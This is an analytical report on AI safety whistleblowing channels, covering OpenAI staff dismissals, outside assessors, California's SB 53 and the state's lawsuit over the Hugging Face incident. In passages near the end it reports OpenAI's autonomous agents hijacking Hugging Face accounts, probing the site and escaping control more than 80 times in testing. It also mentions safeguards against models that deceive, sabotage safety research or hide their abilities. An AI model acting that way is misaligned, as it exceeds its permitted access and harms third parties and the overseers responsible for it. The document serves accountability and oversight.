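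OpenAI replies that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a memo to staff, one of its research leaders strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep working with outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. By the letter's count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July calling for slower AI development. But that was before the dismissals, and there is no public survey of how staff have felt since.

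Even a moderate increase in fear could make an assessor much less likely to hear about a fault. Suppose ten employees know that a monitoring system is faulty, and each has a 20% chance of telling an assessor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells the assessor is 89%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 5%, that figure falls to 40%. If only two employees know, it falls from 36% to about 10%.

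The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI engaged in November. The terms for at least one assessor, Apollo Research, restrict what staff can tell it. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An employee who wants to complain about a manager in confidence would still be unwise to use this route.

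thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Anthropic has set at least one rule in advance about what employees may share with outsiders. It said in October that it would give METR's staff access like that of its own employees, and that employees should share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. A rule like this could have prevented some of the argument at OpenAI, though it would not help an employee whose safety concern was about a model's design.

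### The exit agreements of 2024

In an earlier dispute, it emerged in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision for cancelling equity and was embarrassed by it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*.

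In June 2024 a group that included seven former and four current OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, the group wanted AI companies to support a culture of open criticism, not to make or enforce agreements against criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who take concerns to the public. It also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that would fit METR.

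The next month whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Senator Charles Grassley then pressed the company to show that it was not silencing staff. His letter also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed a new model's safety tests to meet the launch date, despite its 2023 pledge to the White House (Press Herald, 2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners. The commission does not appear to have announced any action.

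OpenAI removed the clause, told former employees that it would not enforce it, and that October published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would stop using such terms. But neither company promised that current employees could take confidential safety information to an outside expert.

### Where a complaint can go

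California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of the open letter into law. Large frontier developers must let their safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, update anyone who files a report each month on the company's response, and inform their directors every quarter. The law also bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents and who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only reports made to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority.

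METR is none of these. Korbak's warnings to his own managers might qualify for protection, if he had good reason to think the danger was specific and substantial. His conversations with METR probably would not, even though talking to METR was part of his job.

The table compares the main channels open in December 2026, along with the one that AB 1405 will create.

| Who receives the complaint | Who can complain, and about what | Protection | What the recipient can do |
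|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or the board | Employees, about almost anything | Company policy, and SB 53 for some safety staff | See everything the company holds, if it wants to look |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Safety staff, about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law | A ban on retaliation, and a right to sue | Subpoena documents and seek up to $1 million per violation |
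| The EU AI Office | People who work for or with an AI provider, about breaches of the AI Act | Anonymity, and EU whistleblower law since August 2026 | Demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale |
| The Federal Trade Commission | Anyone, about unfair or deceptive business practices | No special protection for AI workers | Demand documents and testimony, and sue |
| An accredited certifier | Anyone, about a certified company or the certifier's own work | Confidential handling | Ask questions, and suspend or withdraw the certificate |
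| California, under AB 1405 | Anyone who knows of misconduct by a registered auditor | The state's general whistleblower law, for employees | Investigate, and remove the auditor from the register |

The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can submit reports anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office is part of the European Commission, which can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). That makes the office the most powerful recipient in the table. But an employee in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce European whistleblower protection against an American employer.

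The certifier's procedure is the least known. International rules require accredited certifiers to publish their process for handling complaints and to have someone who was not involved in the matter decide them. If a customer complains that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate ignores incident reports, the certifier must consider whether the company's management system is working, and normally refers a valid complaint to the company. The certifier should tell the complainant the result but might not publish it. A dissatisfied complainant can go to the body that accredited the certifier.

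This procedure works only if the certifier investigates properly, which TRUSTe failed to do when users complained about Gratis Internet.

The complaint route in AB 1405 will be of little use until California opens its register of auditors. The White House accord has no such route, since none of its four layers gives an individual employee or a member of the public a way to reach the board committee.

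### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, made one of the first public tests of SB 53 when it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by departing from its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under the framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

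*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards applied only to a model that was also capable of long-range autonomy (working by itself for extended periods). OpenAI said its tests and its experts' judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

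The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

The complaint looks fairly strong on the wording. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule just as a model triggers it should expect people to suspect that it chose the reading that suited it. Outsiders could not say much about autonomy, because OpenAI had the detailed test results and the record of its experts' discussion. An employee who had taken part in that discussion could have told the attorney general whether the experts really agreed.

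The attorney general's office said that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By December 2026, ten months later, there was no public sign of a ruling, a fine or a dismissal of the complaint. The state may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated. Other developers therefore still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous promise, but knowing that a watchdog reads their frameworks closely may persuade some to write them more clearly or promise less.

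### What legal powers add

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress and state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later complained that neither would provide what he and his colleagues had requested, according to his office. OpenAI answered some questions but did not hand over the logs of the incident. Casar had little recourse because an individual member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

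The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), although another report dates it to October. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Not all of these cases were cyberattacks. Bonta's office says that OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions, so the subpoena has not produced a full account.

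California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its testing was unsafe and a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

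The fines in the suit could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change how it tests models, which no certifier or peer can impose, would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

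The Federal Trade Commission has opened a broader inquiry. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Executives who lie under oath face criminal penalties, whereas a company that misleads a peer reviewer or certifier mostly risks its reputation.

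A developer that broke its promises about a dangerous practice would be easier to pursue for deception than one that made none. Complainants who can show that an internal document contradicts a public statement are therefore especially useful to the commission.

### What complainants know

Rival developers have commercial reasons to stay silent, and they often know little about each other's safety practices. When asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman said he didn't know, and that he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

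Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to the New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees say that the company added no new security measures. Their warning correctly identified where the problem was, but it went only to executives with a release deadline to meet. At Peach Bottom, engineers who failed to persuade management went to a regulator that could close the plant.

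Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May, about two months before the main attack. He had no contract with OpenAI to lose, and nobody had limited what he could examine. OpenAI had already disclosed part of the May activity, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than its report described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

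Employees are in a more awkward position. Many own shares in their company and so gain from silence, which OpenAI's old exit agreements made explicit. But they also have to live with what they know, and some would give up money to speak, as Kokotajlo did. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism works partly because AI companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. That fear gives staff complaints some force even without any law, at least while skilled researchers can easily find another job.

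### Rivals, secrets and reprisals

A complaint can be wrong, or come from someone with an interest in the result. For example, Amazon warned officials in June about a model made by Anthropic, a competitor. The best protection against a self-interested complaint is to check its evidence. Anyone could compare the Midas Project's allegation with OpenAI's published framework, but a claim about a private conversation may be impossible to check.

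Questioning a complainant's motives can also be a way to put pressure on critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a three-person non-profit that had supported SB 53, and asked about possible links to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments in that case, so the questions had some basis. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering its lawyers is expensive for such a small organisation.

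A researcher who thinks a new model design is dangerous may be unable to explain why without revealing how it works, which is what the company most wants to keep confidential. An outside assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement could hear the explanation, but only if the company allowed the conversation. Telling the attorney general is legally safer, but few people in that office are likely to understand the design as well as METR would.

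Investigations also move much more slowly than releases. OpenAI has launched several newer models since the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. If the state upheld the complaint, the decision would come too late to affect that release, but it could still change how companies handle the next one.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason for a dismissal. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. But the employee first has to show that they made a protected report. A dated message to a manager would be enough, but a worry raised only in conversation, or in a chat that was automatically deleted, might not be.
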